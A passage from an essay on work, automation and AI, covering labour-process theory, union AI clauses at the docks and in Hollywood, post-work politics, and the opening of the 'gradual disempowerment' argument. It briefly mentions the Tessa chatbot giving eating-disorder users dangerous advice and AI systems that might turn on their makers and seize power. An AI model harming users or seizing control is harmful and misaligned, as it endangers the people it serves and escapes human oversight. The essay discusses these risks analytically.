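Thompson's version doesn't predict that work will be deskilled or that conflict at work will turn into revolution, which makes it easier to defend but harder to test. If supervising workers strictly and giving them a lot of freedom both count as control, it is difficult to name a workplace that would refute the third claim.

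### AI and the knowledge of the workforce

Pasquinelli returns to the older, bolder kind of theory. He argues in his 2023 book *The Eye of the Master* and in *Vectors for Workers*, a November 2025 lecture, that the design of a machine copies the way people have already organised the work. His best example is the computer, which he traces to the division of mental labour. The French mathematician Gaspard de Prony divided the calculation of logarithmic tables among many people, as if in a factory, and Babbage then tried to mechanise this method with his Difference Engine.

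Pasquinelli extends this to AI. Models learn from the recorded work of millions of people, and online pieceworkers have helped to prepare the data, including ImageNet, an image collection important to the development of deep learning. He argues that earlier machines each copied one way of organising work, whereas a large model can imitate many, and so he calls machine learning "the automation of automation". His historical argument is stronger than his claim about present-day models. Engineers didn't base language models on how any office was organised, and a model that learns from the products of work need not reproduce how people divided that work.

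Still, some workplace AI looks much like an application of Taylor's first principle. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during conversations, based partly on how the most successful agents handled theirs. Agents with access resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the best agents became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. Braverman would have recognised the firm's method of collecting its best agents' knowledge and giving it to people who were easier to replace. But the study also found signs that agents learned from the assistant, which is evidence against a simple account of deskilling.

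Employers also use software for some supervision. A 2025 OECD survey, *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, asked more than 6,000 managers in six countries whether their firms used software to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff. About 90% of the American firms did, compared with 79% on average in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. The survey defined such software broadly, and managers are not neutral judges of how their subordinates experience it. The figures measure how common the tools are but provide little evidence of how tightly they control workers.

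*AI and the Future of Work* (Dollars & Sense, 2023) describes a cruder case, in which the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States replaced its unionised workers with a chatbot called Tessa, then withdrew it after it gave users dangerous advice. Managers overestimated how much of the work they had transferred to the machine, as they had when they first put unskilled operators on numerically controlled tools.

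### A theory that needs workers

All of these arguments are about people who still have jobs, so they remain useful for as long as automation is partial. Someone who expects AI to take over only some tasks can ask who will do the rest, how closely managers will watch them, and whether the machine is reliable enough for the firm to do without workers' judgement. Braverman matters more when more work is left for people to do, so it is fitting that Chibber's podcast episode on him, *How Work Got So Bad*, follows one arguing that AI is unlikely to cause sweeping economic disruption.

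If machines fully replace workers, the employer buys no hours of labour and so has no gap to close between the hours he pays for and the effort he gets. A deskilled worker has less leverage than a craftsman because he is easier to replace, but the employer still needs one or the other. If the employer needs neither, the difference between them no longer affects his profits. He also has no use for responsible autonomy or a game that keeps operators interested. Only the second of Thompson's four claims could survive in roughly its present form, as a claim about competition between owners of machines.

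Pasquinelli argues that automation always depends on living labour. He points to model collapse, the deterioration of AI models that learn from the output of other models. But if AI does need fresh human material, it might need people only as a source of data. People produce data by talking, shopping and writing to friends, often without pay and with no practical way to withhold it collectively. A firm can depend on such people without their having any leverage over it.

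Dollars & Sense comes closer to addressing this problem. The article treats work as a way of keeping a population in order, so capitalists need most people to have jobs even while they try to reduce their reliance on labour. If AI eliminated those jobs, capitalists would lose this form of control, and the article predicts that brutal repression would replace it. How well repression would work depends on police, soldiers and the money to pay for them, and a theory of the workplace is little help in judging that.

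## Where workers' power comes from, and what substitution does to it

A worker who is easy to replace can still have some leverage, through a union or through a job in which even a short stoppage is expensive. In *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (2000), the American sociologist Erik Olin Wright called the first kind of leverage associational power and the second structural power. He counted works councils and seats on company boards as sources of associational power, alongside unions and parties.

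Wright gave two examples of structural power, a tight labour market and a strategic position in a key industry. In *Forces of Labor* (2003), the sociologist Beverly Silver turned them into separate categories. She called the first marketplace bargaining power, which workers have when their skills are scarce, unemployment is low, or they can get by without the job. The second, workplace bargaining power, belongs to workers who can disrupt a much larger operation by stopping their own part of it. An anaesthetist has marketplace power because few people can do her job. A baggage handler has little marketplace power because an airport could train a replacement fairly quickly, but he has workplace power because planes leave late or not at all when he and his colleagues strike.

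A machine that could do the anaesthetist's job would weaken her position as soon as hospitals could buy it. The baggage handlers would keep their workplace power until the airport had machines installed and working in their place, which might take years. Their union could last longer and keep its funds, offices and legal rights, but once the machines were working, a strike would cost the airport nothing.

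### Why employers may gain from strong unions

Wright thought that strengthening workers harms their employers only up to a point, whereas Marxists and mainstream economists usually agree that it always does. He argued that a graph of employers' interests against workers' associational power would look like a backwards J. The line starts high, where workers are disorganised, drops as they organise, and then climbs part of the way back as their power grows further.

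He got this shape by adding two effects. As workers gain power, employers lose the freedom to fire people, set pay and change technology as they like, and most of this loss comes early. Once a union can prevent arbitrary dismissals, for example, extra strength adds little to its members' job security. Workers' power also benefits employers, but only later, because the benefits depend on a union strong enough to hold both its members and the employers to a bargain.

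Strong unions can benefit firms by sustaining demand for their products. Each firm would like to pay its own workers little while other firms pay theirs well, so that people can afford its products. Where unions are strong everywhere, no firm can undercut the others on wages. Centralised unions can also help limit inflation. When workers are scarce, firms bid against each other for them, and a centralised union can restrain wages in a way no single employer could. Wright's main example is Sweden until the mid-1980s, where unions, employers' associations and a social-democratic government managed this together.

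There are also benefits inside the firm. German works councils give employees a say in decisions that managers elsewhere make alone. Workers who have that say and expect to keep their jobs have less reason to hide what they know or obstruct new equipment. The machinists in Noble's history, by contrast, held back output because they feared a cut in the piece rate.

The right-hand side of the curve never rises as high as the left. Employers do best when workers cooperate without being organised, and they settle for a compromise because strong unions deny them that option. Wright admits that direct evidence for this is hard to find, and his evidence for the dip in the middle is also indirect. Calmfors and Driffill compared 18 rich countries between 1963 and 1985 and found that economies performed best where wage bargaining was either highly centralised or highly decentralised. But centralisation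 is only a rough measure of workers' power, and economic performance a rough measure of employers' interests.

### The curve when nobody needs to cooperate

Wright observed that compromise would become fragile if the curve only sloped downward, because employers would then always gain by weakening workers. Full substitution would remove most of what makes the curve turn upwards. A firm without workers would have no problems for a works council to solve, and unions would have no labour shortage to manage by restraining wages.

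Firms might benefit for longer from having customers with money. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models competing firms that automate too much even for their own combined profits, because each firm keeps all of its wage savings but bears only part of the lost sales. In the model, no voluntary agreement among the firms would hold. Unions as strong as Sweden's might be able to enforce one, but they would have to do so while losing members.

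Full substitution would also remove much of the downward part of the curve. Strikes and restrictive work rules can't hurt a firm that employs nobody, so the curve within the firm would be flat. In politics, it would probably slope down the whole way. Citizens could still vote to tax the owners of machines, who would get less back for their taxes than employers do now because they wouldn't need a healthy, well-trained workforce. The owners would therefore have more reason than Swedish employers had to resist a redistributive government, though whether they could defeat it would depend on the political system.

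### A bargaining example

The effect of a machine on wages is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that a worker produces goods worth 100 an hour and could earn 15 an hour elsewhere. A machine could do the same job at a cost of M an hour. By hiring her the employer avoids paying M, and by accepting the job she gives up the 15, so an agreement is worth M − 15 to the two of them together. If they split this gain equally, her wage is

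w = 15 + ½ × (M − 15)

A union might win her 80% of the gain instead, in which case 0.8 replaces the ½.

| Cost of the machine (M) | Gain from agreeing | Wage with an equal split | Wage if a union wins 80% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80 | 65 | 47.5 | 67 |
| 50 | 35 | 32.5 | 43 |
| 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 5 | none | no hire | no hire |

Without a machine, the employer's alternative would be to produce nothing. The gain would be 85, and an equal split would give her a wage of 57.5. Once a machine costs less than 100, her output no longer affects her wage. At M = 50, she is as productive as before and still has the job, but she earns 25 less because the employer could buy a machine.

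The union is worth 10.5 an hour to her when the machine costs 50 and nothing when it costs 15. Organisation raises workers' share of a gain but cannot create the gain itself. If the machine costs 5, the employer would pay her no more than 5 and she would accept no less than 15, so there is no wage they could agree on.

The figure of 15 could also change. If machines displaced people in other trades, the reserve army would grow and her alternatives would get worse. If they fell to 3, the employer whose machine costs 5 would hire her again, at 4 an hour. This is the mechanism behind Liu's reading of Marx, in which displaced workers become cheap enough for somebody to employ. It keeps people in work, but it does not guarantee them a wage they can live on.

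The example assumes that the employer can switch to the machine immediately and that nobody can stop him. Organised workers can challenge both assumptions. If a law or a union contract bars the machine that costs 5, the employer's alternative is again an idle plant, and an equal split again gives the worker 57.5. The ban creates no new output, and it leaves the employer with 42.5 an hour instead of the 95 he would get with the machine, so he has a strong reason to get rid of the ban.

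He could also pay her for permission to use the machine. He would pay up to 52.5 an hour, and she would accept anything above 42.5, because she would also earn 15 elsewhere. At 48, for example, both would gain, and the machine would do the work.

### The docks

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts have received container royalties since 1960. Shipping companies pay a royalty on each ton of containerised cargo to make up for the work that containers eliminated, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. The dockworkers could demand this because most of the cargo that passes through the ports has no other quick way into the country.

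Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), used that position again in October 2024. A three-day strike closed the container ports and won a promise of a 62% raise over six years, but left the dispute about automation unsettled. Fortune (2024) reported that the union opposed any full or partial automation that would hurt existing jobs. The union reached a deal in January 2025, shortly before a second strike deadline. The contract covers 24,000 employees at 14 ports (FreightWaves, *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*). Schuler (2025) reports in *Done Deal* that nearly 99% of the members who voted approved it.

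The union got less than it had asked for. The *Master Contract* between the union (the ILA) and USMX, the employers' alliance, bars ports from opening fully automated terminals or using fully automated equipment to handle containers before the end of September 2030. It also bars them from using remotely operated cranes to load and unload ships. But the contract defines "fully automated" as "devoid of human interaction", so the ban on full automation doesn't cover a crane that works by itself for part of each lift.

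Before introducing most other new technology, an employer must negotiate with the local union for up to 120 days. If they can't agree, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute, then an arbitrator makes a binding decision. The union can therefore delay a machine and influence how many people work with it, but it has no veto. It did secure a minimum of one operator for each new yard crane whenever the cranes are serving ships and trucks at the same time. At a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, employers had been able to assign one worker to several cranes, which he controlled through a video feed.

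Labor Notes points out that semi-automated cranes need less labour than conventional ones, even counting the extra jobs, and that they keep spreading. The Port of Virginia planned to add 36 to the 116 it already had.

The enforcement terms are unusually concrete. The union can call for an independent audit of any new system, and an operator that has broken the rules must pay $10,000 a day into a fund for the workers. That would pay about 23 dockworkers for an eight-hour shift at the top basic rate of $54 an hour, which applies from October 2026. An operator might be willing to pay it for a machine that replaced a hundred people. But if the operator refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour, which the contract otherwise generally forbids during its term. This is a much bigger threat, as long as the port still needs dockworkers.

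Political support helped too. President Biden declined to use his power under the Taft-Hartley Act, a 1947 labour law, to intervene in the strike, though business groups urged him to. Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly backed the union's position on automation before the final talks.

Dennis Daggett, the union's executive vice-president, gives a different explanation in *A Message from ILA International Executive Vice President Dennis A. Daggett*. He says the union showed employers productivity studies that persuaded them to invest in people over robots. That argument works only as long as the studies favour people. He also tells members to expect a new focus on absenteeism and productivity. Daggett was defending a deal he had helped to negotiate, but the exchange he describes fits the rising part of Wright's curve, where employers offer security and get cooperation in return.

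### Hollywood

Screenwriters struck for months in 2023, partly over AI, and 99% of those who voted approved the resulting contract, Michigan Public (2023) reported. The Writers Guild of America East's *Artificial Intelligence* sets out the AI terms. AI does not count as a writer, so a studio can't hand someone a machine-made script and pay only the lower fee for a rewrite. The studio must tell writers when material it gives them comes from AI, and it can't make them use AI. Writers who want to use AI need the studio's consent.

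These terms protect the pay and credit of writers whom a studio hires, but they don't require it to hire any. The guild also failed to settle whether companies may train AI on its members' scripts, and only reserved the right to argue that they are not allowed to.

In 2026 the writers reached a deal within weeks and without a strike, which Fortune (2026) called a surprise. It runs until May 2030 and keeps the 2023 terms on AI. According to the Writers Guild of America (WGA) summary of the contract, a studio that licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system must now notify the guild, which can ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but this does not entitle writers to payment. The guild's priority was its health fund, which had suffered because the shrinking industry offered fewer jobs. Most minimum rates rose by only 1.5% in the first year. WGA (2026) reports that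 90% approved the deal in the vote.

Screen actors had more to lose immediately, because a studio can use AI to copy a particular performer. Such a copy, called a digital replica, could keep a production going while the actor was on strike. Under the 2026 contract, producers may not use a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could have refused to work. This clause protects the strike, which actors rely on to enforce everything else. But producers can still alter a recorded performance without further consent if they stay within the script they gave the actor, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

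The actors got weaker protection against synthetic performers, AI-generated characters that do not copy any identifiable person. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, was expected to demand that a producer using one pay into a fund the equivalent of a human actor's fee. Such a payment would raise M in the bargaining example. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, the studios refused, saying they were not yet using synthetic performers.

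Producers stated that they do not intend to give a human role to a synthetic performer unless it brings "significant additional value" compared with a human actor, including what they could do with a replica of a real one. They must notify the union and bargain, and if they break these commitments, an arbitrator can award damages larger than the fee a human would have received. The contract does not define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who negotiated for the union, argues that this uncertainty will deter producers, as will a process that he expects to take about a month.

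That may work while synthetic performers are a novelty. If they became good and very cheap, studios might tolerate a month's delay and occasional damages. The dockworkers' rules are easier to enforce because an auditor can count operators and cranes, whereas "value" is a matter of judgement. Still, Screen Daily reports that 91.4% of the actors who voted approved the deal. The deal also raised minimum pay by 3% a year, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*.

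### Does AI erode workers' power or rearrange it?

In *General Purpose, Specific Consequences*, Juan Grigera, who works on international development at King's College London, agrees that employers use AI to tighten their control over workers. But he thinks the usual account, in which new technology simply weakens labour, is technologically determinist because it takes for granted that employers succeed. He argues that AI rearranges class power, closing off some ways for workers to act and opening others.

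Grigera draws on Wright, Silver and the Jena Group, a team of German labour researchers that added institutional power to the list. Workers have this power through legal and contractual rights, which can outlast the balance of forces that produced them. For example, the dockworkers' ban on full automation will bind employers until 2030, even if they could run a port without workers well before then.

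The Hollywood contracts support him in another way. The right to refuse a digital copy of herself would have been useless to an actor in 1990, because nobody could make one. Now producers want such copies, and she can withhold her consent. Labor Notes expected the jobs added on the New Jersey docks to involve maintaining the cranes. Those maintenance workers might gain workplace power as each becomes responsible for more machinery, much as coal miners once had power because so many industries ran on coal.

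But leverage can move from one group of workers to another only if someone still needs the second group. Synthetic performers could remove the leverage actors get from withholding consent, and machines that repair cranes would do the same to maintenance workers. Grigera's argument gives good reason to doubt that employers will get everything they want from partial automation, but much less reason to be confident that workers would keep leverage under full substitution, when any remaining power would have to come from institutions or from outside the economy.

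### Employer power as the real cause

Bivens and Zipperer (2024) argue in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* that technology has very little to do with what has gone wrong for American workers. Both are economists at the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank with close ties to unions. Since 1979, they say, pay has grown nearly as fast as productivity only for people in the top tenth of earners. They blame policies that weakened unions, let the minimum wage lose value and tolerated high unemployment, whereas many other economists blamed computers, which they thought had made less educated workers less valuable.

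They think the disagreement depends largely on beliefs about how wages are set. In a perfectly competitive market, neither employers nor workers have any power, so if a group's wages fall, either demand for its labour has fallen or supply has risen. Economists who start from this model look for a change in demand and attribute it to computers. If employers have power over wages, pay can fall simply because workers have become weaker. On this view, an employer with too much power can use new technology to take a larger share of what the firm produces, but the same technology could raise wages if power were more evenly balanced.

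Bivens and Zipperer's best evidence comes from the late 1990s, when the internet was spreading and productivity growth picked up sharply. If technology were the main problem, workers should have suffered, but unemployment was very low and most people's wages grew well. They conclude that governments should keep unemployment low, improve social insurance and make it easier to form unions. They support AI clauses in union contracts, but doubt that national rules about AI at work would achieve much.

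Bivens and Zipperer illustrate this doubt with hiring software. In the mid-2010s many employers used programs that automatically rejected applicants who had been out of work for more than six months, and some people proposed a ban. Bivens and Zipperer reply that there were too few jobs, so a ban might have helped one unemployed person, but only by taking the job from another. When the economy recovered, long-term unemployment fell faster than unemployment as a whole.

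Their policies would help the worker in the bargaining example as long as the machine was expensive. Suppose low unemployment raised what she could earn elsewhere from 15 to 30. If the machine cost 50, an equal split would raise her wage from 32.5 to 40. If the machine cost 15, this employer would not hire her, but she could take the other job at 30. She would then depend on a second employer who had no cheap machine to do her work.

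There were plenty of such employers in the late 1990s. People who lost their jobs to computers could look for work in trades that computers had barely affected, and governments could create more of that work by stimulating spending. The period is good evidence that fast technological change need not hurt workers when other employers are hiring, but weaker evidence about AI that could also do the new jobs, since extra spending might then lead firms to buy more machines. Bivens and Zipperer accept that AI could be the technology that finally harms most workers, though in March 2024 they saw no evidence that it was doing so.

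## Post-work thought and full automation as liberation

The dockworkers and screenwriters used their leverage to defend jobs, but post-work thinkers would rather use it to free people from needing jobs. They agree with Marx that machines reduce the labour that production requires, and they welcome this as long as people who lose their wages get an income in some other way. Beckett's *Post-Work* (2018) describes a loose transatlantic network of these thinkers that formed in the early 2010s. Its members disagree about whether a post-work future must include a basic income.

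### Why people work for wages

The American political theorist Kathi Weeks makes a case against wage labour that barely mentions machines. In *The Problem with Work* (2011), she argues that a society needs production, but that making nearly everyone's income depend on a job is a social convention, which also keeps people disciplined. Weeks thinks the convention survives because people complain about a particular job or boss but take the need for a job for granted. She borrows a comparison from John Stuart Mill, who wrote that serfs at first complained of their lords' tyranny but not of the lords' power.

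The work ethic, the belief that work is a moral duty and the proper centre of a life, helps to keep this convention in place. In a short article, *The Problems with Work* (2014), Weeks argues that employers depend on this ethic more now than they did in the industrial era. A hotel manager can't script everything a receptionist says to guests, so the manager needs someone who wants to do the job well. If workers stopped believing in the ethic, employers would lose something valuable. Weeks draws on the "refusal of work", an idea from Italian Marxists of the 1960s and 1970s, who rejected work as the centre of life but did not reject useful activity.

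Weeks demands a guaranteed basic income and a thirty-hour week with no cut in pay. The basic income would support people who look after children or elderly parents without a wage. It would also help people with jobs to bargain, because they could afford to hold out longer.

She told Briales (2021), in *La pregunta no es cómo producir igual o más riqueza social*, that support for a basic income shouldn't depend on whether machines cause mass unemployment. She argued that talk about technology distracts people from the states and companies that decide how to use it. Her case would therefore still hold if AI replaced few workers, but it is less help if AI replaces nearly all of them, because workers can put pressure on an employer by holding out only if the employer wants them back.

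### From free time to free goods

André Gorz, an Austrian-born French philosopher, took the idea that free time is the true measure of wealth from the Fragment on Machines and added a plan for sharing that time. Suppose a town needs 4,000 hours of work a week, which 100 people supply at 40 hours each. If new machines halve the hours needed, the town can keep 50 people at work and leave 50 unemployed, or it can have all 100 work 20 hours. Gorz wanted the shorter week, but he saw that hourly wages would then no longer be enough for people to buy what the town produced. In a passage that the American writer Peter Frase quotes, Gorz says that purchasing power should depend on how much wealth a society produces, not on how much work people do.

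Gorz broke with Marx over who would bring this about. In *Farewell to the Working Class* (1980), he argued that automation was shrinking the industrial workforce that Marx had expected to take over production. He also thought large-scale industry would always involve some work that people could not truly control, so he cared more about reducing that work than about who ran it. For years he wanted to tie a guaranteed income to a modest lifetime quota of work, and he accepted an unconditional income only in the 1990s.

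Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams turned these ideas into a political programme in *Inventing the Future* (2015). The Pensive Quill's *Technological utopias nuts and bolts* (2016) quotes their four demands: full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income and a weaker work ethic. Machines would take over as much work as possible, a shorter week would share out the rest, and the basic income would replace lost wages. A weaker work ethic would help the basic income win support, because most voters would probably reject it if they still thought that only workers deserve an income.

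Srnicek and Williams share Marx's view that machines built for profit could free people's time. They add a strategy, which they consider urgent because of what they call surplus populations, people for whom capitalism has no use. According to IEET's *Demanding a Post-Work World*, a commentary on their book, they think governments already manage such people through slums, mass imprisonment and immigration controls.

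Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) relies more on falling costs. Bastani argues that digital technology is bringing a "third disruption", comparable to the invention of farming and the industrial revolution. In the Fragment, machines reduce the labour needed to make goods. Bastani extends this to energy and raw materials, because he expects solar power to get cheaper and companies to eventually mine asteroids. If an extra unit of something costs almost nothing to produce, society could give it away. He would begin with free public services such as housing and transport, which he prefers to a basic income.

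Briales, who translated Weeks into Spanish, worries that this kind of utopianism may be dangerous because it relies on mines that do not exist to solve shortages of lithium and nickel. Prices can also fall without reaching zero. Solar power, for example, still requires paying for panels, land and cables, even though sunlight is free.

The British journalist Paul Mason applies a similar argument to AI in *Artificial intelligence and the end of capitalism*, written for The New World in late 2025. Writing software takes labour and capital, but then everyone can use it at once and another copy costs almost nothing. Its owner can charge for it only because the law restricts copying. Mason would pay the creators and then treat what they made as a public good. He would also shorten working hours and separate income from work.

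Mason connects this shared knowledge with Marx's general intellect and credits Marx with predicting that it would "blow capitalism sky high". Marx actually wrote that the new productive forces could blow up the limited "foundation" on which capital produces, and Mason concedes that Marx dropped the idea when he wrote *Capital*.

The theory of free information only partly applies to AI. A trained model is information and is cheap to copy, but running it takes chips and electricity, and a chip processing one person's request can't process another's at the same time. Even if a government abolished patents and copyright and made companies publish their models, whoever owned the data centres would still decide who could use AI on a large scale.

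Srnicek's later work addresses this more directly. Progressive Geographies' *Nick Srnicek, Silicon Empires* (2025) describes his book *Silicon Empires* as treating AI as likely to strengthen the largest technology companies. *AI, Capitalism and the Future of Work*, from the podcast Extrapolate, presents his main concern as who owns AI systems and how states deploy them, rather than robots taking every job.

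### Frase's four futures

Frase doubted that automation would lead to any particular kind of society. In *Four Futures*, which the socialist magazine Jacobin published in 2011, he assumes that machines can do all the work, then varies whether energy and materials are plentiful or scarce and whether people share them as equals or live under an elite that controls them.

| | Equality | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
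| **Abundance** | Communism: people take what they need and work on what they like | Rentism: owners of designs and patents charge everyone else for access |
| **Scarcity** | Socialism: people plan together how much each may consume | Exterminism: the rich keep what there is and exclude or kill the rest |

Frase illustrates communism with the replicator from *Star Trek*, a device that makes any object on demand. In a communist society, people would still compete for reputation. But a musician's fame wouldn't give her political influence, whereas under capitalism money tends to bring every other kind of status.

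Under rentism the replicators still exist, but anyone who wants a cup of tea has to pay the company that owns the pattern for tea. Frase doesn't call this capitalism, because the owners live on licence fees rather than on wage labour. Their customers need money for the fees, but few would have jobs. Some could work as designers, marketers, lawyers and guards, until software and drones took over much of that work. The rich might also hire servants for show, rather as Ricardo had imagined. Owners as a group would gain by giving people money to spend, but each would prefer that the others paid. If they did agree on a basic income, rentism would combine it with automation and still have a ruling class. This supports Dinerstein and Pitts, who reject the argument in *A World Beyond Work?* that automation and a basic income necessarily promise a better future.

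In Frase's version of socialism, nobody has to work, but the planet can't support unlimited consumption. Everyone receives an income as a right and uses it to buy permits for a certain amount of energy and materials. People could trade these permits, much as firms trade carbon permits. Planners would mainly limit what people consume, unlike Soviet planners, who concentrated on what factories should produce.

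Exterminism starts from the same shortage, but with an elite in charge. Like Marx, Frase argues that owners and workers under capitalism depend on each other even as they fight over what is produced. Robots end only the owners' dependence. The poor then become "merely a danger and an inconvenience", in a line from Frase's 2016 book that Szetela quotes in a review.

Frase considers what the rich might do about the danger. They could buy the poor off, but that uses up scarce resources and may encourage further demands, until the rich fear for their property again. They could retreat to gated communities and private islands protected by drones and hired guards, but these defences might one day fail. The remaining option is to kill the people outside. Frase adds, in an interview with Karlin in *Futures Shaped by Automation and Catastrophe*, that the rich might not need a campaign of genocide,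 because wars over resources, disasters and untreated epidemics could have the same result. Commonweal points out that this is worse than the world of *The Hunger Games*, whose rulers have to keep workers alive for their labour.

An owner who has no need of people might ignore them, so losing one's usefulness doesn't explain this outcome by itself. Frase supplies two further motives, fear of revolt and competition for resources. The fear makes sense only if the poor can still do harm, and in that case the owners have a reason to pay for peace. His evidence that paying fails is the crisis of the welfare state, when employers came to fear for their profits and their control of the workplace. But welfare recipients then lived alongside workers who could strike, and in a fully automated economy nobody could squeeze profits by striking. Competition for resources is the stronger motive, because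 the owners could use the land that feeds the poor for their own plans.

Fourteen years later, *The Intelligence Curse* and *Gradual Disempowerment* also centred their arguments on people no longer being needed. Frase, however, keeps a human elite firmly in control of its machines throughout, and attributes mass death to scarcity combined with hierarchy. Kulveit and colleagues think the elite could lose control as well. Frase also offers his futures as simplified models, not forecasts.

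### Who would make the owners share?

In an interview for Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung's *We Can Be Certain That Capitalism Will End*, Frase says that political struggle will decide whether automation brings unemployment or free time. He cites the eight-hour day and paid leave, which socialists and trade unionists won. But unions won these partly by striking, and strikes would be useless if machines replaced all workers.

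The programme could even speed up the loss of leverage. Frase dislikes the slogan "demand full automation" because he thinks it calls on capitalists to be better capitalists. He would rather have workers push up wages, so that employers have a reason to invest in machines. Marx's example of stone-breakers, whose wages were so low that nobody bought the machine that could replace them, suggests that Frase is right about the incentive. But each success would leave fewer workers who could stop production by withholding their labour. A movement that won full automation before a basic income would have to demand that income when it had the least leverage.

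One answer is for workers to win the institutions early, by accepting machines in return for shorter hours, a guaranteed income or a permanent claim on the proceeds, as the dockworkers did with container royalties. This could work if substitution took forty years, because each trade could bargain while its employer still needed it. If it took five years, most workers would have no union to negotiate for them, and legislatures might not yet have passed a bill. The gains would also have to last, and Frase himself doubts that a strong welfare state is stable under capitalism. He reads the crises after the 1970s as evidence that owners eventually find the limits on their profits intolerable, and then either roll back the gains or face a break with capitalism.

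Srnicek and Williams put more weight on building a political majority. They model their strategy on that of an opponent, the Mont Pèlerin Society, a group of free-market intellectuals founded in 1947 who spent about three decades developing ideas and contacts before governments took up their programme. Interviewed in Typesetter's *Conditions Given Rise to the Collapse of Neoliberalism Have Not Changed* (2026), Williams still says that "the only game is a long-term one" and doubts there is any short cut to an advanced socialism, but if automation replaced workers quickly, there would not be thirty years to prepare.

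It might, however, produce a majority sooner. When machines displace one trade at a time, everyone else can see it as someone else's problem. If accountants, drivers and programmers all lost their jobs within two years, they would have a common interest before the next election. Weeks thinks the pandemic greatly boosted the idea of a basic income, although she didn't know how long the boost would last. A sudden majority would still need a worked-out plan and enough control over the state to enforce it against very rich opponents.

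The remaining answer is to take ownership of the machines. Suppose a country has an income of 100, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to owners of capital. A public fund that owns a fifth of the capital receives 8. If full automation then raises national income to 400, all of it going to capital, the fund receives 80, which is more than the 60 that all workers together used to earn. Citizens would have this income without striking for it, provided they controlled the fund and the law still protected its property.

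Timing matters even more here. A fund that already held the shares would gain if machines replaced workers quickly, but a government that began after wages had collapsed would have to tax the owners or seize their assets, and for that it would need the power its citizens had lost. Mason's plan to weaken intellectual property has the same difficulty. He expects the people who control digital technology to become more powerful than any monopolist or dictator of the past 200 years, long before AI can out-think people, but he doesn't explain who would overrule them. Williams now says that *Inventing the Future* should have put much more emphasis on confronting capital directly.

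### Benanav on slow growth

The historian Aaron Benanav thinks the automation theorists have misunderstood why good jobs are scarce. In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), he uses the term "automation discourse" for the belief, common on both left and right, that new technology is causing mass unemployment and will soon produce a largely automated economy. He accepts that jobs are insecure and demand for labour is weak, but he blames slow economic growth. He argues that manufacturing, which once drove the world economy, has slowed and nothing has replaced it. *An End to Growth* (Dublin Review of Books, 2021) summarises this part of his thesis.

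The reasoning depends on the fact that employment grows at roughly the growth rate of output minus the growth rate of productivity, or output per worker. If output grows by 5% a year and productivity by 4%, employment rises by 1%. If output growth then falls to 1% and productivity growth to 2%, employment shrinks by 1%. Someone who looked only at the lost jobs might blame robots, even though productivity is growing half as fast as before.

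Productivity figures support Benanav well for the decades before he wrote. Rapid automation across the economy should have raised output per hour quickly. But according to Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), US productivity growth slowed sharply in the 1970s and has had only one burst since, at about 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s. One response from the left, Workers' Liberty's *Automation will not abolish work* (2021), welcomes his attack on predictions of a work-free utopia but finds his central argument unconvincing.

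AI has since made it harder to extend Benanav's argument into the future. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, from early 2026, reports that the latest models can complete complex tasks lasting hours with little supervision, though their effect on output remains small. Software in 2020 could not do this. These new capabilities don't affect his account of the past, but they weaken any forecast that machines will stay too limited to replace most workers.

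The economic evidence is less clear. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, finds real gains in studies of particular tasks but no clear effect yet in national figures. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that firms adopting AI increased employment by 10% over the following two years, although growing firms may be better able to afford AI. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports an expert's more optimistic claim that productivity growth doubled in 2025 and that companies are starting to see returns on their investments. The Bureau of Labor Statistics figures on output and hours fit a modest improvement in productivity better than mass replacement of workers. But these figures only reflect what firms have done with AI so far, and firms usually take years to reorganise around a new technology.

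If slow growth continues, workers will keep some leverage and post-work movements will have more time, but there will be less new wealth to share. Benanav rejects basic income as the main remedy. He argues that if people controlled production together, they could share out the necessary work and guarantee everyone the goods they need without waiting for further automation.

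## The AI disempowerment argument

Post-work thinkers count on governments to make the owners of machines share, and on voters to make governments do it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voters could keep this power over governments once machines did most of the work. They describe a process in which companies, governments and individuals replace people with better or cheaper machines, each for ordinary reasons, until people have little influence left. This process needs no plot and no sudden jump in what AI can do. It is slower than the dangers that worry most writers on AI risk, who focus on misuse or on an AI system that turns on its makers and seizes power.

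### Why institutions serve people

Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. Two things sustain it: deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the fact that these systems run on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
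4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may struggle even to stay alive.

Kulveit and colleagues call a society "aligned" if it gives people what they want, borrowing a word that AI researchers normally apply to a single AI system. They aren't claiming that present societies are just.

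The argument depends mostly on its second step. Voters control their city explicitly when they remove a mayor. Police officers who refuse to clear a square because their cousins are in the crowd also limit what the mayor can do, but implicitly. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this implicit influence matters more than elections. They think people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. For the same reason, nobody can directly measure how much it contributes.

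### The economy

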